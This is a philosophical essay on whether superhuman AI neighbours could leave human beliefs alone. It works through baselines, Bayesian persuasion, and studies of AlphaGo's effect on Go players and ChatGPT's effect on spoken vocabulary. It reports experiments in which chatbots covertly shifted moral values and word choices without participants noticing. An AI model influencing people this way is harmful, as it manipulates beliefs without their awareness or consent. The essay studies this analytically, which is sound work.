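# Can superhuman neighbours leave human beliefs alone? The baseline problem for non-interference

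## The question and the terms it needs

The baseline problem is the difficulty of stating a rule of non-interference with belief, which would require one party to leave another's beliefs alone. The rule looks simple between equals who can separate. It becomes hard to state when one party is far more intelligent than the other, lives beside it permanently, and changes the world the other forms beliefs about whenever it acts. Anyone who complains of interference compares what a person believes now with a baseline, which is what that person would otherwise have believed. With a permanent neighbour of this kind, there may be no baseline.

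The neighbours are minds, probably digital, that far exceed humans in reasoning and prediction and share the world with them permanently. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives reasons to take that prospect seriously. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could vastly outnumber humanity within a fraction of a human lifetime. Processor clocks also run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people do. Their subject is the division of resources, but they name a practical difficulty that also applies to belief. A policy protecting humans and animals would have to last indefinitely, even though highly capable machines outnumber and outpace those it protects. Permanence matters at least as much for belief, because people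 can try to correct their thinking after a visitor who distorted it leaves, but they get no such chance with neighbours who stay.

### Limits on persuasion

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later addressed belief directly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, which lists claims about how humans and digital minds might live together, including some about persuasion and the deliberate modification of minds. It suggests that powerful AI systems, or humans using them, might find people easy to persuade, and that neurological technology might allow fairly fine control of human motivation. One resulting harm is that a person accepts a change of motive without foreseeing its drawbacks, and the new motive then makes the person unwilling to reverse the change. This is a problem for any rule that relies on complaints. Something similar could happen with belief. Someone who has been convinced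 by a neighbour that the neighbour is reliable may stop looking for reasons to doubt it, and will report no interference.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest safeguards that include stricter standards of informed consent, restrictions on some kinds of mental modification, and limits on human exposure to extreme AI persuasion. They would restrict the deployment of such persuasive abilities until finer defences exist. They would also require people who deal with extremely persuasive systems to use special interfaces or "guardian AIs", which they describe as assistants that help a person evaluate arguments made by other AIs. They also raise the possibility of norms or laws against deceit by AI systems in various domains.

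Bostrom and Shulman extend the requirement to use an interface or guardian beyond conversation, to environments that the persuasive systems have significantly modified. They give no argument for the extension, but a simple one is that filtering messages would not be enough. Someone walking through a town that a superhuman mind has rebuilt may receive no message at all, yet the rebuilding determines much of what that person sees and therefore concludes. Iago does something similar on a small scale in *Othello* when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. He also lies to Othello about the handkerchief, but the sight of it in another man's hands helps convince Othello.

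The extension also shows how soon the baseline problem appears. To judge that an environment has undergone significant modification, one has to compare it with what it would have been otherwise, which may be unclear after a century of shared history. A guardian also influences its user, because it is a capable mind whose advice changes what the user believes. It offers a better channel of influence, provided that people have chosen it well, but Bostrom and Shulman themselves note that humans would find it hard to verify that an AI is trustworthy even when it is.

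Bostrom and Shulman do not propose a rule of non-interference. They welcome some influence, since they expect advanced AI could help its users discern more truths and make better estimates. They also decline to endorse their propositions with confidence. *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, posted on the forum LessWrong, apparently by one of the two, describes the text as a working outline from an abandoned book project. The safeguards are best read as suggestions whose supporting argument nobody has yet written out.

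### Influence, interference and baseline

*Influence* here means any difference that an agent's conduct or presence makes to what people believe, intended or not. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover arguments, lies, and a neighbour who releases a cure without comment and so teaches every doctor that the disease is curable. It includes unintended influence because people are already influenced without anyone trying to persuade them. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to evaluate cases in which people end up misled and no identifiable human intention accounts for it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that AI models measurably pull human language towards their own patterns, and notes that optimising a system for engagement changes beliefs and tastes.

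*Interference* is the kind of influence that a rule of non-interference forbids. The definition leaves open which kind that is, because that is the question in dispute. Counting all influence as interference would settle the question without argument.

A *baseline* is the state or course of belief against which one measures influence. Formal work on AI systems that change their users shows why one is needed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that anyone who says a system influenced a human must answer the question "relative to what?" They represent what a person wants as a reward function, and compare how it develops with how it would have developed without the system. The same question arises for belief. The definition includes a course as well as a state because beliefs change anyway. Even if nobody interferes with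 a woman's beliefs between the ages of twenty and forty, they will change, so a neighbour who froze them would not be leaving them alone.

The *baseline problem* is the difficulty of finding a baseline that is well defined, free of the neighbours' influence and worth protecting. A candidate can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, the medical beliefs of a population that has never heard of bacteria may be free of superhuman influence, but it is far from clear that they are worth protecting.

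### What influence does not imply

The fact that your neighbours influenced a belief is usually only a weak objection to it. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Studying at Oxford seemed to be part of why he accepted the distinction, even though it is no reason to think the distinction sound.

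Vavova calls a factor an irrelevant influence on a person's belief if it has influenced the belief but does not bear on its truth. Such factors influence nearly all beliefs, so if their presence alone made a belief irrational, few rational beliefs would remain. Some cases are still troubling, and she uses an invented experiment to show why. Subjects watch a video, read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and conclude that the therapy works. The experimenters then reveal that subliminal cues in the video primed half of the subjects to read the data that way, but will not say which half. A subject cannot now reply that the therapy does work and that she was lucky to escape the priming, because she has reason to put the chance that she was primed at about one half. The experimenter also believes that priming is possible in principle, but she has no comparable reason to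 worry about her own belief. Vavova's principle is that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken about it, where that reason is independent of the belief and of the arguments and evidence for it.

An influenced belief may be true, and its holder may be justified in keeping it even after learning where it came from. Whether superhuman neighbours have kept a rule of non-interference is therefore a separate question from whether people's beliefs are true or justified. Vavova asks what a believer should do on discovering an influence, whereas the rule concerns what the influencer may do. A neighbour who steers an entire population to the truth about some question may still have broken the rule.

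According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Manipulation influences someone in pursuit of a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. Both change what people believe. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment that fits the definition of manipulation. Short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted participants' moral values in a chosen direction, and the shift persisted. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as about equally likable and convincing, from which the paper infers that the attempt went largely unnoticed. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since a person may notice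 persuasion and not mind it.

Philosophers do not agree on what makes an influence manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also describes manipulation that works through the target's situation without changing the target's beliefs. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a malingerer who wants a hospital bed pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist does not believe him, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him, so he manoeuvres her into giving him a bed without deceiving her.

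On some trickery accounts of manipulation, a ban on manipulation alone would avoid the baseline problem. Robert Noggle, for instance, once defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, and one can apply that test without knowing what the person would otherwise have believed. But the ban would also permit much that a rule of non-interference seems intended to exclude. Superhuman neighbours could argue humanity out of its religions, honestly and with excellent reasons, without manipulating anyone.

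### The argument against non-interference

The following argument that the rule has no content is a reconstruction, and none of the works named so far states it in this form.

1. Non-interference means leaving people's beliefs as they would be without interference.
2. Leaving beliefs in that condition requires an uninfluenced baseline, a state or course of belief to which the neighbours have made no difference.
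3. Whatever permanent neighbours do, or refrain from doing, affects what people believe.
4. So no uninfluenced baseline is available.
5. So no conduct counts as non-interference.

The first premise is close to a definition. It gives no guidance on its own because it uses the word "interference" on both sides without specifying what a condition free of interference is. Premise 2 specifies this by equating freedom from *interference* with freedom from *influence*. This step is substantial but easy to miss, since the two seldom differ enough to matter in ordinary life.

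Premise 3 is an empirical claim. The neighbours' actions change the evidence and surroundings from which people reason, and their inaction is also informative, at least to people who know the neighbours could have acted. Writers on public policy make a related point about a cafeteria manager, who has to put some food at eye level even if she would rather not influence her customers. The neighbours' permanence strengthens the premise, because no future period will be free of them.

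The step to line 4 depends on what "available" means. If a baseline is available only when the neighbours have some option that would leave human beliefs unaffected, then line 4 follows directly from premise 3. A defender of the rule may answer that a baseline need only be something we can specify and compare with, even if nobody can now bring it about. Such a baseline could be what people believed before contact, what they would believe in a world without the neighbours, or what they would believe if the neighbours did nothing. The argument succeeds only if each of these is ill defined, influenced by the neighbours, or not worth protecting.

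According to line 5, one cannot even say what keeping the rule would involve. This is a stronger claim than that everyone always breaks the rule, since a rule that is always broken still has content. If line 5 is true, the rule does not distinguish silence from a worldwide propaganda campaign, and anyone who objects to the campaign needs some other ground.

### Four replies

People who hold the *incoherence view* accept the conclusion that a rule of non-interference has no content, because no uninfluenced state of belief exists. They can still think that some influence is harmful, but they hold that protecting human thought requires different rules, such as a ban on deceit.

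The *degree view* accepts that all conduct has some influence but denies that all conduct interferes equally. On this view, the rule requires the neighbours to interfere less, roughly as a rule against noise requires quiet rather than perfect silence. The view has a precedent in the literature on manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, places influences on a continuum from clear manipulation to its clear absence, with no sharp boundary.

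A reply from *motive* rejects premise 2. It holds that influence becomes interference because of the aim or attitude behind it, so a neighbour who changes beliefs only as a by-product of farming or building has not interfered with them. Versions differ over how much of an aim they require. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator can have the aim of getting someone to do what he wants without being aware of it, and can be merely reckless about the means. Michael Klenk requires even less, only that the influencer disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the person it affects. Either standard might extend from manipulation to interference.

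The remaining reply is to fix the baseline by agreement. Two farmers who dispute a boundary can have it surveyed, and afterwards they can say exactly who has trespassed, even if nothing in the land itself marks the line. Humans and their neighbours might likewise agree on which conduct counts as leaving belief alone. They might, for example, permit trade and construction but forbid unrequested advice on politics. Patricia Greenspan has suggested something comparable for manipulation. In her view, when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties, and those terms vary from one relationship to another.

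## How presence alone changes what people believe

Premise 3 of the argument against non-interference holds that permanent neighbours affect human beliefs whatever they do or don't do. This would happen in several ways, some much harder to prevent than others. Kamenica (2019), reviewing economic work on persuasion, offers a way to begin sorting them. Most economic models explain behaviour by preferences, technology and information, so anyone who wants to change what people do can change their incentives, make an action easier, or provide information. All three can change beliefs as well as behaviour. People may also copy their neighbours, or defer to them because the neighbours know more, even if the neighbours offer them nothing.

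### Conduct as evidence

Imagine a river town whose people put the probability of a serious flood this year at 0.2. Their superhuman neighbours keep installations on the low ground and never discuss the river. The townspeople think the neighbours would move the installations uphill with probability 0.9 if a flood were coming and with probability 0.1 if not, since they sometimes move things for other reasons. One morning the townspeople find that the neighbours have moved the installations uphill.

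Bayes's rule gives the belief the townspeople should now hold. The probability of a flood and a move together is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a move without a flood is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The total probability of a move is therefore 0.26, and the probability of a flood given a move is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The neighbours only wanted to keep their equipment dry, but moving it more than tripled the town's original estimate of 0.2. Leaving it in place would have cut that estimate to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03, which is about a seventh of the original.

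Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives an exact condition for avoiding this. He calls a signal neutral if it leaves every prior belief unchanged, which requires it to be equally likely whatever the truth is. The neighbours' conduct meets the condition if they are as likely to move uphill when no flood is coming as when one is. They could stay on the low ground every year and sometimes lose everything, move uphill every year, or decide by tossing a coin. Each policy requires them to ignore what they know about the river.

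| Chance of a move if a flood is coming / if not | Belief after a move | Belief after no move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the middle row, the neighbours forecast better, and the same move up the same hill makes the town almost certain. This kind of influence therefore grows with the neighbours' ability, even if their aims and manners stay the same.

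Even the coin works only if the townspeople know about it. Suppose the neighbours toss a fair coin while the town still assumes the old probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The town will then put the chance of a flood at 0.69 half the time and 0.03 the other half, an average of 0.36, although the neighbours' conduct now carries no information about the river. To prevent this mistake, the neighbours would have to explain the coin, which would itself change what people believe. The coin is also neutral only about floods, because anyone who watches the move still learns that the neighbours can shift a factory overnight.

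### What an unchanged average leaves open

Before anyone looks at the hill, the town can work out what it should expect to believe afterwards. Its estimate will rise to 0.69 with probability 0.26 and fall to 0.03 with probability 0.74, so the average is 0.2, the same as now. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of later beliefs "Bayes plausible" when its average equals the starting belief, as a rational observer's always does. If the townspeople could foresee that a look at the hill would raise their estimate on average, they would already have reason to raise it.

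The equality rules out one sort of push, since rational people cannot expect, by their own reckoning, that evidence will lead them towards a particular answer. But it does not determine how far their beliefs move in each case or what they then do, so it does not show that conduct of this kind is neutral on balance.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show how much room this leaves with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both begin with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her belief reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result honestly. With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with one that always reveals the truth she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An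 incriminating result then occurs in 60 per cent of cases. Half of the defendants in those cases are guilty, so the judge's belief is exactly 0.5. She is indifferent at that point, and the model assumes she then does what the prosecutor prefers, so she convicts. In the remaining cases she is certain the defendant is innocent. Her average belief across all cases is still 0.3, but she now convicts in 60 per cent of them instead of none, even though she knew throughout that the prosecutor had designed the investigation to get convictions.

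The flood example has the same structure, except that there is no designer. If the town evacuates whenever its estimate of the chance of a flood passes one half, it will never evacuate on its prior alone, but it will evacuate in 26 per cent of cases when it can watch the neighbours.

The average stays the same when it is calculated from the townspeople's own prior, but the neighbours may not share that prior. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study how a sender can influence a receiver whose prior differs from the sender's. Suppose the neighbours put the probability of a flood at 0.6. They then expect to move with probability 0.58, and they expect the town's estimate to average about 0.41 afterwards. The neighbours can therefore foresee that an ordinary precaution will, on average, roughly double the town's estimate, and could choose their conduct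 with that in mind, while the town cannot foresee this. Someone who knows more can thus shift a believer's estimate in a predictable direction even though the believer expects no change on average.

### Silence as evidence

When the installations stayed on the low ground, belief fell because nothing happened. Silence can have the same effect, and economists have worked out when it does. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples, and that the seller knows the number and cannot lie about it. If the label is blank, they can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a label promising at least six apples means exactly six. The seller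 gains nothing by withholding the number, and so discloses it.

Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. In equilibrium the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledges that this result rests on strong assumptions, including that the buyer can verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. If buyers cannot tell whether the salesman has any information, his silence is weaker evidence, because salesmen with no information are silent too.

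Unlike an apple seller, superhuman neighbours may have motives that people know little about. People can still draw conclusions from the neighbours' silence, as long as they think the neighbours are more likely to speak in one case than in the other. Suppose the townspeople put the chance of a flood at 0.2, and are sure that the neighbours would warn them of any flood they foresaw and would never raise a false alarm. If the townspeople think the neighbours would have a 0.5 chance of foreseeing a coming flood, silence lowers their estimate to 0.11. If they think that chance is 0.9, silence lowers it to about 0.02. The more capable people think the neighbours are, the more the silence reassures them, and the more harm it does if the reassurance is mistaken.

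A known policy of never discussing rivers would leave the estimate at 0.2, since silence would then be equally likely either way. Such a policy does avoid influence, but most people would want an exception for catastrophes. With that exception, people could again infer from silence that the neighbours foresee no catastrophe.

Neighbours who spoke freely would still have to choose what to say, because they would know far more about the river than anyone in the town could absorb. They could not use the full disclosure that solves the problem in the apple market. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's observations, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Neighbours with nothing to sell might choose more fairly.

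### Whether all behaviour communicates

The familiar slogan "one cannot not communicate" seems to establish premise 3 without any arithmetic. Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson stated it in *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967) as one of the axioms they drew from work with families in therapy. The textbook *A First Look* adds the corollary that one cannot not influence.

The communication scholar Michael Motley challenged the axiom in 1990. *On (Not) Observing Behavior Interactionally* (Beach, 1990) summarises his worry that the axiom makes communication nearly synonymous with behaviour. Motley argued that the axiom contradicts each of four claims that textbooks commonly make about communication: that it is interactive, that it involves encoding (putting a thought into a form for someone else), that it consists of an exchange of symbols, and that it can be more or less faithful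 to what the sender meant. For example, a diner who asks for the salt encodes a message, but one who merely salts his food may not be addressing anyone.

Janet Beavin Bavelas, who co-wrote the book, published a reply to Motley in the same journal that year. On the University of Victoria's *Pragmatics of human communication* page, her research group says much of its work derives from the book's ideas or even challenges them.

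Even if Motley is right about communication, that does not undermine premise 3, because influence includes more than communication. A cook who sees a guest salt the soup learns that the guest found it bland, whether or not the guest meant to tell her. Premise 3 therefore needs only the corollary about influence. The flood calculation supports that corollary better than the slogan does, because it also shows the conditions under which conduct influences belief. People must observe the conduct and think it depends on the fact in question.

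Beach argues that silence is significant when an answer is due, as it is after a greeting. He is replying to Motley, who described a person who says "Hi" in a corridor, gets no answer, and becomes aware of having failed at something. Beach suspects that the axiom's weak point is its first word, "One", because it focuses on a single individual instead of the sequence of actions between people. Grossman's blank label is likewise informative only because buyers expect a seller with apples to fill it in.

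Most of what the neighbours refrain from doing is not due in this sense. If they have never commented on the town choir and nobody expected them to, the singers learn nothing from their silence. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that everything the neighbours do or omit affects every belief. It is plausible if it means that whatever they do will affect some beliefs, and that is enough to create a problem for a rule that covers all belief. To raise the same objection to a narrower rule, such as one that covered only religion, one would have to show separately that the neighbours' conduct bears on religious questions. It might well, since the mere existence of superhuman minds is relevant to what many religions teach about the place of humans in creation.

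### Changed surroundings, options and prices

So far, the neighbours have changed only the evidence about the river, but they can also change the river itself. If they build a dam, a flood becomes less likely, and a townsperson who still believes the probability is 0.2 is mistaken. Nobody would want the neighbours to preserve that belief. The dam also prevents the floods that taught earlier generations how the river behaves, so the townspeople's grandchildren may conclude from real experience of a dammed river that rivers are calm.

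New options and incentives tend to change beliefs more slowly, by changing what people spend their time doing. If the neighbours sell cheap and reliable food, few people will keep farming, and the knowledge of soil and weather that farming teaches will become rare, even though nobody tried to change farmers' minds. People may also take an option as a recommendation if the neighbours have made it the default.

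Traders reveal information through prices. Grossman describes how buyers who expect wheat to be scarce tomorrow bid up today's price, which passes their knowledge to people who store wheat but have no direct knowledge of future demand. A superhuman wheat trader would do this with every large purchase. It could keep its forecast private only by not buying, or by buying in a pattern unrelated to the forecast, such as by tossing a coin.

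### Go after AlphaGo

Deference resembles inference from conduct, except that people take the neighbours' opinions or choices as evidence about what is right. The best-documented case comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs followed over the next year. Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

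Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied the wider profession in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used KataGo, itself a superhuman program, to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. A move scored higher the closer its chance of winning was to that of KataGo's preferred move. Average quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose markedly after 2016 and 2017.

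After the programs appeared, players also tended to make novel moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues defined the novel move as the first in each game to produce a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data. Before the programs, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

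Memorising the programs' moves probably explains some of the professionals' improvement, but tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that the players' judgement changed as well. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. When Shin and colleagues added 600,000 simulated program moves to the record, dated just before the programs' arrival, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

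The study compares one period with another and has no comparison group of professionals without exposure to the programs, so something else around 2016 may have contributed. Six decades of little change make a coincidence less likely. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement. Their data also record moves, so what players believed about good play can only be inferred. The case is still instructive because nobody had to persuade the professionals of anything. They could study the programs if they chose, and a player who chose not to would still have faced opponents who had.

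### Words picked up from chatbots

People can imitate others without judging them to be right. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30,000 machine-learning papers and 1,000 conference presentations. They found that words typical of chatbots, such as "significant", had become more frequent in talks as well as in abstracts. But speakers often read talks from a script, which a chatbot may have helped to write.

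Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked instead at unscripted conversation. They have since extended the study to podcasts from as late as April 2026. They used a classifier trained on human ratings of spontaneity to select 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated a baseline for how often people would have said it if ChatGPT had never appeared. They built this baseline from a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

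Use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was about 44 per cent above this baseline between 13 and 18 months after the release. It was about 30 per cent above in education and business podcasts, but fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more frequent in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible margin. Use of "delve" later fell to 15 per cent below the baseline in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in a sample across all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also changed how often later models used it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their baselines.

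People who avoid a word because machines use it are influenced by the machines as much as people who pick the word up from them. Noticing an influence and resisting it may therefore not return people to their uninfluenced baseline, because they may overcorrect.

Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out ChatGPT's influence on their baseline, since it could in principle affect every word, including those they used for comparison. They reply that the gap between the words ChatGPT favours and the rest would still reflect its preferences. That is a fair defence of their finding, but it leaves them without a baseline known to be free of influence. This problem has arisen after less than four years with ChatGPT, a neighbour that is in most respects far from superhuman.

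Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether direct contact is enough to change how someone speaks. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had covert instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". Players then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58 per cent of these descriptions and the alternative in 23 per cent. Only 15 players noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

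Choosing "mug" over "cup" doesn't commit anyone to a belief about mugs. Yakura and colleagues leave open whether associations and habits of thought spread the same way as words, but they give a reason to expect that any such influence would spread widely. Many people talk to a few systems, and in the researchers' simulation of a social network, a well-connected source that never changed its word also spread that word to individuals who had no direct contact with it. They have not traced such a chain among real speakers.

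### Availability and deliberate persuasion

Nothing in the podcast data suggests that anyone wanted people to say "delve". Yakura and colleagues call this kind of influence incidental and contrast it with persuasion by AI. Their experiment falls between the two, because the researchers chose the words in advance but the chatbot gave no reason to prefer them. The 2026 experiment on moral values tested deliberate persuasion.

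The people affected can't easily tell these cases apart. Hardly anyone in the picture game noticed the chatbot's vocabulary, and few people in the moral-values experiment seem to have noticed the persuasion. Applying a rule against persuasion would therefore require evidence that surveys of human opinion would not supply, such as the neighbours' instructions, their aims, or how they would have acted if the effect on belief had been different.

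People can counter some of the incidental routes themselves. Speakers dropped "delve" when they learned where it came from, though they overcorrected. But the townspeople can't sensibly disregard the installations on the hill, because the move to the hill is good evidence of a flood. A ban on persuasion would also have made little difference to Lee Sedol. Playing AlphaGo made him doubt his old moves without any argument from DeepMind, so DeepMind could have spared him the doubt only by keeping AlphaGo from playing him.

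## Beliefs before contact, and beliefs in a world without the neighbours

The argument against non-interference succeeds only if every candidate baseline is ill defined, influenced by the neighbours or not worth protecting. Two obvious candidates are sets of beliefs that the neighbours could not have influenced. The *historical baseline* is what people believed before the neighbours arrived. The *counterfactual baseline* is what people would believe now if the neighbours had never existed.

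### Holding beliefs where they were

The historical baseline has the merit of being a matter of fact. If researchers had asked a million people about God, vaccines and property in the year before contact, nothing the neighbours did later could change what those people had believed. The baseline would be well defined for the questions the researchers asked.

Whether people's beliefs before contact are worth protecting is much less clear. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. The simplest way to apply this definition to an AI system is to compare her with how she was before she used the system, but they object that people change anyway, often for the better. A news recommender that keeps a reader informed changes her beliefs every day.

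The objection becomes stronger over decades. Suppose the neighbours had arrived in 1950, when most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. By 1970 most accepted it, largely because of evidence from the ocean floor. This is a large departure from the 1950 baseline, although humans made it by themselves. To keep geologists' beliefs at that baseline, the neighbours would have had to hide the evidence from the ocean floor or discredit the people surveying it, which is about as intrusive as interference with belief can be.

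The historical baseline also has gaps. Before contact, nobody had a view about whether these particular neighbours keep their promises, and people born after contact have no earlier beliefs to serve as a baseline. If digital minds become more capable gradually, there may be no date of contact.

### Each generation's idea of normal

A society that wanted to keep its old beliefs might also lose track of them. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how this happens in a 1995 article on how his colleagues judged the abundance of fish. Each generation measured changes from the stocks it first saw, commonly ignoring the starting points of earlier generations. Pauly called this "shifting baselines", and it could make a century-long collapse look like a modest decline to everyone who lived through part of it.

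If 80 per cent of people hold some religious conviction when the neighbours arrive, and the share falls by five percentage points in each generation, it will have halved to 40 per cent after eight generations. People who enforced a rule of non-interference by comparing the present with their own youth would never find much to object to, because each generation would see a fall of only five points.

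Archives would help, but old beliefs are harder to recover than the size of old fish catches, because later readers may no longer use the words in the same sense. Neighbours who do not age might be the only ones who remember the whole period, in which case people would have to ask them what humanity used to think.

Baselines shift after improvements too. People born long after the abolition of slavery take its absence as normal, and they lose nothing by it. Pauly's mechanism explains why a gradual change goes unnoticed, but someone who complains of interference must still show that the neighbours caused the change and that it matters.

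### Influenced by humans alone

Before contact, parents, churches, markets, newspapers and governments had already shaped human beliefs, sometimes by force. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly treats preferences as dependent on a person's physical and social surroundings, abilities and past behaviour. It distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and does not look for preferences free of all these influences. So if pre-contact beliefs count as uninfluenced, "uninfluenced" can only mean "influenced by humans alone", and that restriction needs a justification.

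Human sources can be unreliable. A humans-only baseline would protect beliefs taught in a dictator's schools, and would classify the neighbours' publication of documents the dictator had hidden as interference.

A better justification is that people are roughly matched against one another. A salesman may outwit a customer, but customers compare notes, get consumer laws passed and sometimes become salesmen themselves. They might have no comparable defence against a mind that could predict which sentence would persuade each of them. This is a good reason to worry about superhuman influence, but it depends on the gap in ability and has little to do with species. It applies equally to a human government that controls every newspaper, and hardly at all to a digital mind no cleverer than its audience. An argument from variety isn't specific to digital minds either. Millions of parents make different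 mistakes, while a few systems that talk to everyone may make the same mistake everywhere, but so might a single human broadcaster with a worldwide audience.

Franklin and colleagues suggest another possibility with their idea of a preference-change preference, a preference about how one's preferences are formed. People might similarly want to form their beliefs by arguing with other people, much as a climber might refuse a helicopter to the summit. This wish deserves some weight, but it supports the restriction only for people who have it. Someone who would rather learn from the neighbours can appeal to her own wishes in the same way.

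Soon after contact, it also becomes hard to say what counts as human influence. A girl may learn a remedy from her mother, who may have learned it from the neighbours. And if the neighbours learned to reason from human writing, as present AI systems did, some of what they pass on comes indirectly from humans.

### The nearest world without them

The counterfactual baseline includes changes in belief that would have happened without the neighbours. Geologists, for example, would still have changed their minds about continents. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to apply this baseline to recommender systems. One estimates the "natural shifts" in users' preferences by approximating what would happen with no recommender. Another lets designers specify a "natural distribution" for the parts of a person's state, such as beliefs and moods, that they do not want the system to have an incentive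 to change.

We can fairly easily imagine a website without its recommender, since users could see the newest posts first, but a century without a permanent neighbour is much harder to imagine. The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, helps to explain why. To evaluate "if Ann had struck the match, it would have lit", we consider the possible worlds (complete ways things could have gone) where Ann strikes the match. We then pick those most like the actual world and ask whether the match lights there. If the actual match is dry and there is oxygen in the room, it does.

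Stalnaker's theory selects a single nearest world, whereas Lewis allowed several worlds to be equally near and required, roughly, that the result hold in all of them. A well-known example is whether the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, would both have been French if they had been compatriots. Worlds where both are French seem as near as worlds where both are Italian. On Lewis's theory, it is therefore false that both would have been French and false that both would have been Italian. On Stalnaker's, neither claim is definitely true or false, because nothing settles which world to select.

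Ties of this kind are likely when we suppose that the neighbours are absent. The neighbours might be absent because nobody built them, because they came and left, or because they are hiding. People who had watched superhuman minds arrive and leave would hold beliefs that people who had never met any would not.

Specifying that the neighbours never existed narrows the choice, but one must still suppose a reason why they didn't. The world most like the actual one may be one where a laboratory narrowly failed to build them, but another laboratory would probably succeed there a year later. Keeping them away for a century would take a more durable cause, such as a worldwide ban or a war that destroyed the chip factories. People living under the ban would think differently about technology from people living after the war, and it is hard to see why either world should count as closer to the actual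 one.

Small differences can then compound. If the neighbours' absence changes one person's opinion in the first year, and the number of people affected doubles every year, it will affect about a million people after twenty years. Most differences die out long before that, but a few may decide an election or lead someone to found a religion, and nobody could predict which.

This indeterminacy affects some beliefs more than others. In every nearby world without the neighbours, people presumably believe that stones fall. Suppose the share who believe in an afterlife varies between 40 and 70 per cent across those worlds. Then there is no fact about exactly what the share would have been, but on Lewis's account it would have been at least 40 per cent. If the actual share is 5 per cent, the neighbours have made a difference, even though that difference has no exact size.

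### Different people

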